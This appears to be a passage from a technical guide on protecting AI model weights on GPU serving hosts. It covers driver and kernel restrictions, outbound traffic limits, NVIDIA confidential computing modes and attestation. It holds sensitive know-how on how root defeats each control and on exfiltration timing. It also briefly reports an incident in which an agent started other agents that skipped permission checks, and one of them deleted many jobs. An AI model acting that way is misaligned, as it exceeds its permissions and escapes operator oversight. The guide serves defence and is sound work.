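An operator who doesn't use confidential computing can still restrict these tools through the driver, the operating system, the container software and the network. The operator can reasonably start with restrictions that are already the default or need one line of configuration, because others require a restart, a new container image or changes to the network.

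### Counters and debuggers

The driver limits performance counters to administrators by default, so the operator only has to leave that setting in place. According to NVIDIA, an ordinary user who starts Nsight Compute then gets only an error message. Timelines and power readings still work, so the restriction hides only part of what a profile can reveal about the architecture.

An operator can easily lose this protection when an engineer needs to profile a program. *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, a help page from the GPU cloud company Crusoe, shows how one driver option opens the counters to every account on an H100 host. The R610 drivers make this unnecessary by providing separate permissions, each a device file that an administrator can open to a single user or group. One permission covers only the user's own programs, and another covers the whole GPU.

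According to NVIDIA, these permissions apply to every GPU that the user can already open, so an administrator can't limit them to one card. The driver's older status flag doesn't reflect these permissions, so it can show that only administrators have access when other accounts have it too. A reviewer therefore has to check the device files as well.

The main control on debuggers is ptrace_scope, a Linux setting with four levels. At level 1, a common default, users can normally debug only programs they started from the debugger. At level 2, only root and holders of CAP_SYS_PTRACE can attach. At level 3, not even root can attach, and the setting can't be lowered until the host restarts.

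Level 3 blocks CUDA-GDB and CRIU, as well as ordinary tools such as py-spy, which shows where a Python program is stuck. Engineers can make up for some of this by configuring the serving program to print its call stack when it receives a signal. Level 2 is more practical if they need to debug live hosts in emergencies.

### Containers and core dumps

A serving container normally needs none of the capabilities that allow debugging, profiling or checkpointing. It needs the device files for its own GPUs and, if it uses RDMA, for the network card. GDRCopy's device file should be included only if the communication library uses it, in which case removing it would slow small messages. The container also shouldn't share the host's process list, because that would let its users find other programs to debug.

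A "privileged" container receives every capability and device file, so anyone who can start one effectively has root. Kubernetes, the usual software for running containers across many hosts, lets engineers attach a temporary debugging container to a running one. An admission policy, a set of rules that Kubernetes checks before it starts a container, can refuse both kinds of container. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes using such policies to control container privileges and network access. Monitoring programs that read performance counters still need extra privileges, so operators should run them in a separate container.

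GPU core dumps should stay off unless engineers need them, and should then leave out all four kinds of memory. The main loss is evidence from a crash that nobody can reproduce. You notes that the standard build of vLLM lacks line information, so a dump can name the faulty function but not the line. Operators can make reduced dumps more useful by rebuilding the software with line information in advance. This doesn't save any weights, though it adds details of the source code to the program.

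You also describes a setting that makes the CPU wait for each kernel to finish before launching the next. It can help locate an error without a dump, but it can't identify a faulty kernel inside a CUDA graph.

### Direct access over PCIe

Kernel lockdown is a Linux feature that limits what root can do to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In "integrity" mode, Linux blocks programs from opening BAR windows directly, even if they run as root. It also loads only signed kernel modules, which include drivers. A stricter "confidentiality" mode blocks several ways of reading kernel memory, which disables some of the tracing tools that performance engineers use. Root can raise the lockdown level but can't lower it without a restart.

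Lockdown is likely to break some firmware updaters and manufacturer's tests that access the hardware directly. To run them, an operator can drain the host, erase device memory and restart without lockdown.

The protection also depends on where the operator keeps the signing key. Some Linux distributions compile NVIDIA's driver on each host and sign it with a key stored there, so root can sign other modules with the same key. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel modules, which gives root a working driver to modify. Operators should therefore build and sign the driver on another machine. Even then, the signature covers the driver's code but not most of its options, so root can load the genuine driver with the counters open to all users.

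The IOMMU restricts devices rather than the CPU. It can stop a compromised network card from reading host memory that the operating system hasn't assigned to it, but it can't stop root from reading a BAR window. Traffic between two cards on the same PCIe switch may also bypass it unless the operator routes that traffic through the processor.

Full IOMMU protection conflicts with GPUDirect RDMA. A host that serves a whole model alone can usually do without GPUDirect RDMA. Hosts that split a model or pass attention caches to one another would respond more slowly without it, so operators will probably keep it on those hosts and limit which programs can use the network card.

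### Why removing the tools is weak

NVIDIA publishes CUDA container images in a runtime version without compilers and debuggers, and a larger development version that includes them. Using the runtime version in production prevents engineers from running a debugger out of habit and leaves an intruder with fewer tools. It also slows emergency investigations, because someone has to add the tools first.

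Deleting a debugger doesn't remove the right to read memory, because that right belongs to the account. An engineer with that right can install another debugger or copy one in as a single file. They may not need one, because most serving engines run on Python, and a Python script can call the operating system and the GPU driver directly. Profiling is also built into common serving software. PyTorch installs the CUPTI library, and vLLM can start a trace on request if the operator has enabled profiling.

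Operators can strengthen this control by making the image read-only and allowing only approved programs to run. But if Python is approved, an engineer can use it to run almost any script.

### Logging the use of tools

Linux can record when a debugger attaches, a kernel module loads, a device file is opened or the start-up configuration changes. These events are rare on a healthy serving host, so recording them adds little overhead. An administrator can lock the audit rules until the next restart. The records should go to a separate machine that raises an alarm if a host stops sending them.

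Gaps in logging can hide a problem. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Copying data would not have caused such obvious damage.

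Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters. In the October 2026 edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical development work by January 2027, with AI checking them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems.

### Traffic limits sized against the weights

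A serving host receives terabytes of weights but sends out mostly text. Suppose a host produces 10,000 tokens per second across all its users. At about five bytes per token, that is 50 KB of text per second. Sending each token in its own message might take 200 bytes per token, or 2 MB per second.

The table compares these two rate limits with an unrestricted link. The 100 GB column uses RAND's cautious planning size for the trillion-parameter model.

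| Outbound limit | Time to send 100 GB | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 100-gigabit link | 8 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 2 MB per second on each of 100 compromised hosts | 8 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 2 MB per second on one host | 14 hours | 5.8 days |
| 50 KB per second on one host | 23 days | 231 days |

A limit on each host is weak against an intruder who controls many hosts, so the operator also needs a limit at the data centre's exit and an alarm for hosts that send more data than expected from their token count. If the alarm triggers at 10% above the expected 2 MB per second, an intruder who stays just below that threshold would need almost six days to send 100 GB from one host.

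These limits don't slow the loading of new weights, which arrive from outside the host. They obstruct large support uploads, so the operator needs a way to approve exceptions. They also can't apply to traffic between serving hosts, which legitimately move gigabytes at a time. An intruder could use that traffic to send the weights to a machine with looser outbound limits, unless the network prevents serving hosts from reaching such machines.

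Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections called its limits on outbound data "preliminary". The company expected to lower them until it would be very difficult for an intruder to take the weights out before being detected, and said the work had already forced it to understand what data was leaving its systems. Its February 2026 risk report lists the limits among ten notable controls, along with network segmentation and rules against writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. Neither description gives the permitted rate. OpenAI says it blocks outgoing connections from its research infrastructure unless an administrator has approved the destination.

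### What root can undo

Root can get past almost all of these controls, although some of them force a restart.

| Control | How root gets past it | What has to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Counters for administrators only | Root already has access | Nothing |
| ptrace_scope at level 2 | Root already has access | Nothing |
| ptrace_scope at level 3 | Add code to the serving program | The serving program |
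| Container limits | Work on the host, outside the container | Nothing |
| Core dumps off or reduced | Change the start-up configuration | The serving program |
| Lockdown and signed modules | Use a signing key left on the host, or switch lockdown off | Nothing with the key, otherwise the host |
| Image without developer tools | Install the tools | Nothing |
| Locked audit rules | Stop the program that forwards the records, or change the rules | Nothing for the first, the host for the second |
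| Traffic limit in the switches | Not possible from the host | Not applicable |

Forcing a restart makes an attack easier to notice. The host stops serving, reads the weights from storage again and requests the decryption key, so three other systems can record the event. But serving programs also restart after crashes and updates, and a patient administrator can wait for one of those restarts. The key management system will then release the key as usual, because without attestation it can't detect changes to the software.

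Secure Boot lets a host start only signed system software. On distributions that tie lockdown to Secure Boot, lockdown is harder to remove because root must also disable Secure Boot, which usually requires confirming the change at the host's console. Anyone with access to the BMC can give that confirmation remotely.

The controls are more effective against people and programs without root. They prevent an engineer from accidentally saving weights to a shared disk, and they stop an ordinary user, or someone using a stolen log-collection account, from attaching a debugger. They don't stop an intruder who takes over the serving program, because that program can read its own weights without any tool. Only logging and traffic limits help in that case.

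Since these settings can't restrict a user with root access, the operator also has to limit who gets that access and for how long. Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the access expires automatically. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

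Anthropic doesn't claim that these measures would stop a determined member of staff. Its February 2026 report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 covers. It defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An on-call engineer with root access on a serving host fits that definition. The August 2026 report keeps the exclusion, according to the same commentary, and redacts caveats to six of the ten controls without identifying those controls.

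The customer's settings also don't restrict a cloud provider that controls the hypervisor. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threats Anthropic promised to withstand include the providers' own corporate espionage teams. Anthropic says it requires partners to have equivalent controls, including insider protections and approval for access, but a customer can't enforce these from inside its own virtual machine.

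### Whether to stop here

The case for relying on these controls is mainly practical. They need no special hardware, and they barely slow the model unless the operator disables direct transfers. An administrator can restore most tools within minutes when they are needed to diagnose a fault. Someone trying to steal the whole model would have to send a very large file over limited outbound bandwidth without triggering an alarm, and two-party approval would leave a record of who had access.

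However, traffic limits do not protect users' prompts or stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive. Root access is also becoming easier for outsiders to get. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A single flaw that gives an ordinary account root access defeats most of the controls in the table.

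Delaying the stronger measures can also be expensive. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused some model use in its research clusters and examined each workload before letting it resume. It reported that raising its security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Because this work concerned research clusters, it is only a rough guide to the cost in production serving.

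In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. It also added security goals for its hardware platforms because it is running more bare-metal hosts.

Restricting the tools without adding confidential computing is defensible for an operator that trusts its provider and a few administrators, and mainly fears bulk theft by outsiders. It is hard to justify if a state would want to steal the model, or if dozens of engineers and automated agents can obtain root on the fleet.

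## What confidential computing mode turns off on Hopper and Blackwell

A root user on the host can undo almost every control that an operator sets in software. Confidential computing enforces protections in the processor and the GPU instead, so the host's administrators can't read the weights even if they control the operating system and the hypervisor. These protections also disable several tools that engineers use to diagnose faults.

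Confidential computing mode also requires a host processor that can run a confidential virtual machine (CVM), using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The hypervisor assigns whole GPUs to the CVM, and the GPU driver runs inside it. In an operations guide from late 2025, NVIDIA (2025) tells operators not to install the driver on the host. Programs that depend on the driver, including nvidia-smi and DCGM, therefore have to run in the CVM too, and the driver writes its XID error messages to the CVM's log. This means a cloud provider loses most of its health monitoring but still gets what the BMC reports.

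### The settings

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have three confidential computing settings:

- **CC-Off** is the ordinary setting, in which the host can read device memory through the BAR windows.
- **CC-On** blocks the host's access to protected device memory, encrypts the weights and users' data when they cross PCIe, and disables the performance counters.
- **CC-DevTools** keeps the encrypted data path but reopens the counters, so that developers can profile a program under nearly the same conditions.

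On Hopper servers, a separate setting called Protected PCIe (PPCIe) gives eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to one CVM. An administrator has to disable CC-On before enabling PPCIe. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) includes example nvidia-smi output for a PPCIe host, which lists the confidential computing state as "OFF" and shows Protected PCIe on a separate line. A reviewer who read only the confidential computing line would conclude that the host had no protection.

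In CC-On, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. In CC-DevTools, the GPU is ready from the start, which NVIDIA (2025) lists as a known issue in its August 2025 release notes for the R580 drivers. A serving program could therefore start on a GPU in this mode before anyone had checked it. NVIDIA adds that attestation identifies such a GPU and fails, so an operator who releases keys only after attestation succeeds would not hand over the weights.

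### Why changing the setting requires a reset

An administrator normally changes the setting from the host with a privileged tool. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU stores the new value in a small permanent memory chip and applies it only at the next reset. The value survives reboots and power cuts until someone changes it.

When the GPU starts, it reserves the protected memory, blocks the host from accessing it and establishes encryption keys with the driver before any program runs.

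The reset also protects weights that are already in memory. Without it, a host administrator could wait for the model to load, switch to CC-Off and read the weights through a BAR window. Gu and colleagues, who relied partly on NVIDIA's patents, report that the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can access that memory again.

The administrator can still choose the wrong setting for the next start, by mistake or on purpose, so the customer has to check it each time the CVM starts.

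The encryption keys are lost when the driver exits, and the GPU needs a reset before the driver can load again. NVIDIA advises operators to prevent this by turning on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU. An engineer might reload the driver to clear a fault on an ordinary host, but in confidential computing mode this also wipes device memory, and the serving program has to load the model again.

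Nertney also warns that the tool can't change the setting from a host that uses Secure Boot, so the administrator has to disable Secure Boot or make the change from inside the virtual machine. This is probably because the tool reaches the GPU through BAR0, which kernel lockdown blocks. If the operator disables Secure Boot, the procedure needs a step to turn it back on.

### How CC-On closes the routes to device memory

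In CC-On mode, the GPU divides device memory into a Compute Protected Region (CPR) and an unprotected part. The weights and the users' conversations belong in the CPR. A firewall on the PCIe connection blocks the host from reading the CPR. The slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* describe a second firewall, which blocks other GPUs from reading it over NVLink. On Hopper, the contents of the CPR are unencrypted.

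The GPU also restricts the units that do the arithmetic. Once they have accessed the CPR, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a memory fault. Programs move data in and out through the copy engines, which encrypt whatever leaves the CPR.

The weights reach the GPU in three steps:

1. The serving program decrypts the weight files in the CVM's private memory, which the host can't read.
2. The NVIDIA software in the CVM encrypts each piece again with a session key and puts it in a staging buffer, a part of host memory that both the CVM and the GPU can access.
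3. A copy engine fetches the piece, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and writes it into the CPR.

NVIDIA calls the staging buffers "bounce buffers". Someone who reads them on the host, or records the PCIe traffic as Zhu and colleagues did, finds the weights encrypted. But Gu and colleagues found that most of the information accompanying the driver's commands to the GPU, such as message headers, stays unencrypted in these buffers.

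The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, every message uses a different starting value, so the same data looks different each time it crosses the bus. Each message also carries a tag that reveals tampering. The CVM and the GPU keep count of the messages, so the GPU rejects a message that someone has recorded and sent again. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100, all derived from one secret that the driver and the GPU agree on at the start. The copy engines use 32 of these keys.

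A key can run out of starting values, which crashes the program in PPCIe, according to the R580 notes. The values are 96 bits long. If every bit could change, the supply would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages per second, so only part of each value can be changing between messages. Replacing the keys avoids the problem, but the R580 software couldn't do this in PPCIe or on Blackwell. NVIDIA's remedy in PPCIe is to restart the CVM. An engineer who doesn't know about the limit could easily mistake the crash for a hardware fault.

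CC-On also rules out GPUDirect RDMA, because a network card reads device memory through a BAR window and has no key to decrypt what a copy engine sends. Both the August 2025 notes and the later operations guide exclude it. GDRCopy and GPUDirect Storage depend on the same kind of direct access, so they should fail too, although neither document lists them. Data for another host has to pass through the CVM's memory, which is slower. A remote machine can therefore get the weights only if a program in the CVM sends them.

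With a single GPU in CC-On, programs inside the CVM can still share device memory through inter-process memory handles, but the handles don't work outside the CVM. PPCIe doesn't support these handles. In every setting, the serving program can copy its own weights back into the CVM's memory with an ordinary CUDA call, and so can anyone who can add code to that program.

### The scan of an H100's registers

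The host still needs some access to the GPU, for example to reset it, so a component called the BAR0 decoupler leaves a few registers visible and hides the rest. NVIDIA doesn't publish a description of every register, so an outsider can't check from the documentation whether the visible ones are harmless.

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, measured how much the decoupler hides. They wrote a program that simulates an intruder on the host and reads the whole 16 MB of an H100's BAR0 window four bytes at a time, in 4,194,304 reads. They ran it once with confidential computing off and once with it on.

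| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% (about 333,000 reads) | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of readable values fell by a factor of about 320. The decoupler also makes the GPU harder to explore, because an intruder who reads a zero can't tell whether the register is hidden, unused or actually holds zero.

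The 1,042 remaining fields hold about 4 KB, so they can't contain a meaningful part of the weights. A register can still be dangerous if it controls something, such as where a window onto device memory sits. The sliding window that Linux documents for older GPUs would fill 262,144 of these fields. If the H100 had a similar window open over a loaded model, the scan should have returned far more than 1,042 values. The result is consistent with a closed window but doesn't prove it, because a window over empty memory would also return zeros.

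The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can still change. It also covered only one GPU model with one firmware version. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them. Until NVIDIA does, an operator has to trust its choice of which registers to expose.

### Counters, debug ports and the BMC

CC-On disables the performance counters, even for root in the CVM. An engineer who needs them has to switch the GPU to CC-DevTools, which requires resetting it and reloading the model. Whatever was slowing the service down may be gone by then.

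The mode also prevents unrelated users from sharing a GPU. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, it excludes Multi-Instance GPU, the feature that divides one GPU into partitions, so the attack by Chaudhuri and colleagues from a neighbouring partition would not work in that form.

Confidential computing mode also disables JTAG and limits the BMC to basic health data. According to the slides on Hopper, the management bus keeps limited functions, such as resetting the GPU. An intruder in the BMC can therefore interrupt the service. NVIDIA does not intend confidential computing to prevent such denial-of-service attacks.

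With CC-On, an intruder who takes control of the host through the BMC still can't read protected device memory or the CVM's private memory. A flaw like the one in OpenBMC would mainly help an intruder disrupt the service or prepare a more difficult attack.

### Which tools work in which setting

Several NVIDIA documents describe how confidential computing mode affects individual tools, and they are not fully consistent. In the table, "probably" marks a conclusion drawn from how the tool works rather than a statement by NVIDIA, and "unclear" means the documents discussed here don't give a definite answer. The dates are those of NVIDIA's statements.

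| Tool | CC-Off | CC-On | CC-DevTools | PPCIe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-GDB debugger | Works | Probably unsupported | Supported (2023) | Unclear |
| GPU core dumps | Work if enabled | Unsupported | Supported | Unclear |
| Nsight profilers | Work | Nsight Systems blocked (late 2025); counters disabled (August 2025) | Counters available (August 2025) | Unsupported (August 2025) |
| CUPTI | Works | Counters disabled (August 2025); timelines probably blocked | Counters available (August 2025) | Probably unsupported |
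| DCGM activity counters | Work | Probably disabled | Probably available | Unclear |
| DCGM health checks | Work on the host | Probably work inside the CVM | Probably work inside the CVM | Probably work inside the CVM |
| GPUDirect RDMA | Works | Incompatible (August 2025) | Probably incompatible | Incompatible (August 2025) |
| BMC | Broad access to the server and GPU | GPU health data only (August 2025) | Probably as in CC-On | Probably as in CC-On |

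The documents disagree most about the developer setting. NVIDIA's 2023 release notes for CUDA-GDB 12.2 announced support for debugging in CC-DevTools. The August 2025 white paper mentions only one difference between CC-DevTools and CC-On, the performance counters. Someone who read only the white paper might put a host in CC-DevTools to let engineers profile it, and unintentionally let them read the weights with a debugger too. Until NVIDIA clarifies this, an operator should assume that CC-DevTools permits both profiling and debugging, and keep real weights off any GPU in that setting.

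The operations guide adds that firewalls block Nsight Systems "in CC mode", without specifying which setting. The phrase most likely means CC-On, since the purpose of CC-DevTools is to allow profiling. Even then, the guide doesn't explain why the block covers ordinary timelines, which don't need performance counters.

The documents also disagree about CUDA's own timers, which programs use to measure how long GPU work takes. The August 2025 notes list the function for reading these timers as unsupported, but the operations guide described it a few months later as inaccurate and not recommended. A serving program that relies on these timers may therefore report wrong durations without showing an error.

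NVIDIA may call a tool "unsupported" only because it hasn't tested it, and such a tool might still run for someone with root in the CVM. An operator can find out which tools run by loading made-up weights on a test host with the production driver and trying each tool from inside the CVM as root. The test is worth repeating after every driver update, because support has changed from one release to the next.

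### From one Hopper GPU to eight Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on the H100 as a preview in July 2023 and announced general support for a single GPU with CUDA 12.4. One H100 has 80 GB of device memory, some of which must hold users' conversations, so it can't hold a model of much more than 70 billion parameters at one byte each.

Larger models on Hopper need PPCIe, which NVIDIA made generally available with CUDA 12.8. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, have 1,128 GB of memory in total. The trillion-parameter model from earlier would fit at one byte per parameter but leave only 16 GB per GPU for conversations.

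PPCIe doesn't encrypt the traffic between GPUs over NVLink. The traffic is mostly intermediate results calculated from users' text, but it can also include weights if the serving program loads them onto one GPU and distributes them from there. An attacker would have to tap the connections on the GPU board to record it, which is harder than fitting an analyser in a PCIe slot. PPCIe may be acceptable to an operator who is worried only about the provider's administrators, but it is a poor choice for one who is also worried about people with physical access.

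According to the R580 notes, PPCIe is limited to air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs. NCCL is the only communication library it supports.

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink, so several can work together in CC-On without this gap. The August 2025 white paper describes up to eight GPUs in one CVM, but the R580 notes from the same month allow only one and list this limit as temporary. By April 2026, Nertney's deployment guide listed the B200 for single-GPU and multi-GPU use. An operator who planned a large service from the white paper alone could have bought the hardware months before the software supported multi-GPU use.

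| GPUs and setting | GPUs in one CVM | NVLink traffic | Encryption of device memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 in CC-On | 1 | Not used | No |
| H100 or H200 in PPCIe | 8 | Unencrypted | No |
| B200 in CC-On, R580 drivers (August 2025) | 1 | Not used | Not stated |
| B200 in CC-On, 2026 deployment guide | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Not stated |
| RTX PRO 6000 in CC-On | 1 | Not used | Yes |

The two generations also differ in who manages the NVSwitches. In PPCIe, the management program, Fabric Manager, runs inside the CVM. In a setup with several Blackwell GPUs, Nertney installs it on the host. This is reasonable because the data passing through the switches is encrypted, so the host can't read it. A cloud provider can then manage the switches itself, though it can also interrupt the connection.

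The rules are stricter for Confidential Containers, software that runs containers inside CVMs. A draft of NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the B200 and B300 with single-GPU and multi-GPU support. NVIDIA's earlier *Platform Support* page covered the early-access version, which NVIDIA had validated only for single Hopper GPUs on hosts with AMD processors.

With Confidential Containers, every GPU on the host must be in confidential computing mode and belong to the same virtual machine, so an operator can't leave one GPU in CC-Off on a production host for tests. Without Confidential Containers, one Hopper host can run several CVMs, each with its own GPU, according to the R580 notes, and an administrator can set each GPU's mode individually, according to Nertney's guide.

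### Faster PCIe encryption and encrypted memory

The staging buffers slow transfers because the CVM's software has to encrypt the data and copy it into shared memory before the GPU can fetch it. Blackwell hardware supports an alternative in which the processor and the GPU encrypt the PCIe connection itself, so the GPU can access the CVM's memory directly. This uses two industry standards: TDISP, which lets the CVM accept a device as trusted, and IDE, which encrypts the traffic. The processor has to support both standards too, and any PCIe switch between it and the GPU has to let the encrypted traffic through.

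It's unclear when inline encryption will be available. The white paper describes it in one place as an alternative for compatible hardware and software, and in another as something for "the future". The R580 notes mention only staging buffers for the B200. Operators shouldn't count on this faster method until NVIDIA lists it for their exact combination of GPU, processor and driver.

NVIDIA's R580 notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts the data it exchanges with its memory, but they make no such statement about the B200. Some accounts of Blackwell claim that its data-centre GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory, which the notes don't support.

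The difference between the products makes technical sense because the RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips on its circuit board, where someone could probe the connections. The B200's memory is inside the GPU package, which an attacker would have to open. Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA's confidential computing is not meant to resist that kind of attack, and that it would probably destroy the chip. Without a clear statement from NVIDIA, operators should assume that the weights on a B200 are unencrypted in memory.

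### Vera Rubin and other vendors' accelerators

NVIDIA presented the NVL72 version of Vera Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, at the CES trade show in January 2026. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection, including NVLink, in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A very large model could then run across many more than eight GPUs without unencrypted traffic between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the supported platforms, but the history of the B200 is a reason to check the release notes before relying on a particular configuration. The table of tools covers Hopper and Blackwell, so an operator would have to test the tools again on Rubin.

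CC-On and PPCIe are NVIDIA settings, so they don't protect models served on accelerators from AMD, Google or AWS. AMD's SEV-SNP is a feature of its server processors. It protects the memory of a CVM but doesn't by itself protect the memory of an AMD GPU attached to the CVM. Google and AWS mostly run their accelerators in their own data centres, so a customer who wants to exclude the provider's staff has to trust hardware and firmware that the same provider designed.

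Before putting weights on any of these accelerators, an operator should get written answers from the vendor on four points:

- whether the accelerator itself stops the host from reading its memory, or only the driver does
- which connections it encrypts, including those between accelerators
- which debuggers, counters and debug ports it disables, and who can reopen them
- whether a signed attestation report shows the setting to the customer

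## Checking the mode by attestation, and what stays exposed

The host's administrator chooses the GPU's confidential computing mode, so a customer who wants to keep the weights from that administrator needs independent evidence of which mode is on. Attestation provides this evidence before the customer hands over the key that decrypts the weights. It covers the hardware, the firmware and the software that started in the confidential virtual machine (CVM), but not what people do in the CVM afterwards. Researchers have also recently shown several ways to forge part of the attestation.

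### The steps of GPU attestation

Gu and colleagues traced the process on an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software:

1. NVIDIA fuses a unique private key into each chip during manufacture and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Software can't read the private key.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, the attestation key. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the measured data changes.
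3. The verifier, normally a program in the CVM, collects a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the others. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurements of components such as firmware and configuration, and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
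5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. A mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state.
6. If every check succeeds, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and the driver starts accepting work.

The attestation result also includes a nonce, a number used for only one attestation, according to NVIDIA's list of result fields, *GPU Claims*. If the verifier picks a new random nonce each time, nobody can pass off an old report from when the GPU was in the right mode as current.

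A correct report shows that the GPU is genuine, runs firmware that NVIDIA recognizes and has the expected configuration. The 64 measurements don't cover every register or the contents of device memory.

Attestation can fail even when nobody has tampered with the GPU. According to an NVIDIA advisory, a repair can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU, which changes its measurements. Drivers before r550.127.05 don't recognize the change, so attestation fails even though the GPU works normally. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists another known fault, a mismatch in measurement 9, with a workaround that includes fully stopping the virtual machine. Such false alarms could tempt an on-call engineer to bypass the check, but keeping the host out of service until someone finds the cause is safer.

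### How key release enforces the mode

Attestation alone only produces a result, which a careless operator can ignore. Key release makes decryption of the weights depend on that result. The weights reach the host as encrypted files, and a key server outside the host withholds the decryption key until it receives valid evidence. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes this arrangement, in which NVIDIA's remote attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements of the CVM before the CVM can receive secrets such as model decryption keys.

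A host left in CC-DevTools should fail this check and have only encrypted files, so the mistake takes one host out of service instead of exposing the weights.

The key server should check the evidence itself or use a verification service that it trusts. NVIDIA also offers a local verifier that runs inside the CVM, but someone who has altered the CVM could make that verifier report success.

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. This is enough for checking the GPU's mode, because changing the mode requires a reset, which wipes the weights. It is less adequate for flaws that researchers discover while the host is running, and NVIDIA's R580 notes recommend regular attestation. The CVM also shouldn't save the key to disk, because it could then load the weights after a restart without attesting again.

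The connection to the key server can also be a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to the standard protocol for encrypted connections. An attacker could let a client verify a genuine machine and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems. SC Media doesn't mention any theft of model keys, but an operator whose key server uses attested TLS should ask the supplier how it prevents this attack.

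An operator can test key release with a worthless key. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the operator to register the hash of the CVM's software image before the key server releases any production key. NVIDIA also lists attempts that must fail, including:

- starting an altered image
- using a GPU that isn't in confidential computing mode
- presenting expired reference data
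- opening a session in the running container with Kubernetes' exec command

The operator should test the second case with both CC-Off and CC-DevTools, because CC-DevTools is the more likely mistake on a host that engineers have recently profiled.

### The ready bit in CC-DevTools

The driver's ready bit can be on even if the GPU has not passed attestation. NVIDIA's operations guide describes the bit as tracking whether the infrastructure has met the attestation requirements, but a user can also set it by hand, and in CC-DevTools it is on from the start.

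Suppose an engineer switches a host to CC-DevTools to investigate a slow kernel and forgets to switch it back. The setting survives the next reboot, and the host returns to the fleet. The driver accepts work, and a dashboard that displays the ready bit shows nothing wrong. If the startup script gets the weight key from an ordinary key management system that checks only the service's account, the real weights load onto a GPU that allows profiling and probably debugging.

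The encrypted data path still works in this mode, so the extra exposure is mainly to people and programs inside the CVM. Even so, the operator may believe for months that these tools are disabled. Reviewers should check the key server's records instead of the ready bit. Each key release should have a matching attestation result that identifies the GPU and its mode.

Clearing the bit is also a poor way to correct the mistake. According to the operations guide, if someone clears it after attestation, the driver fails to load and the whole virtual machine needs a reset.

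### Debug flags on Intel and AMD processors

The CVM has its own debug setting, which Intel TDX stores as an attribute of the virtual machine and AMD SEV-SNP stores as a bit in the machine's policy. The software that launches the CVM sets it, and in a rented data centre the provider usually controls that software.

With debugging on, the hypervisor can use the processor's debug functions to read the CVM's memory in decrypted form. While a model loads, that memory holds decrypted weights and the key to the weight files. It also holds the session keys that protect traffic to the GPU. The GPU's report would still be correct, because the GPU is in the right mode. Checking the GPU without checking the processor therefore gives little protection.

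Both processors include the debug setting in their signed reports, but in a separate field from the launch measurement (the hash of what the CVM started with). A verifier that compares only the launch measurement would accept a CVM with debugging on.

| What the key server should check | Required value | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPU mode | CC-On, or PPCIe with NVIDIA's separate PPCIe verifier | Engineers could profile and debug the model, or the host could read device memory |
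| TDX debug attribute | Off | The host could read the CVM's memory |
| SEV-SNP debug bit | Off | The host could read the CVM's memory |
| Software measurements | Those of an approved image | The CVM could contain a login shell or a program that copies weights |
| Firmware versions | Recent enough to include security fixes | An attacker could use a known flaw |
| Nonce | The number just sent | Someone could present an old report |

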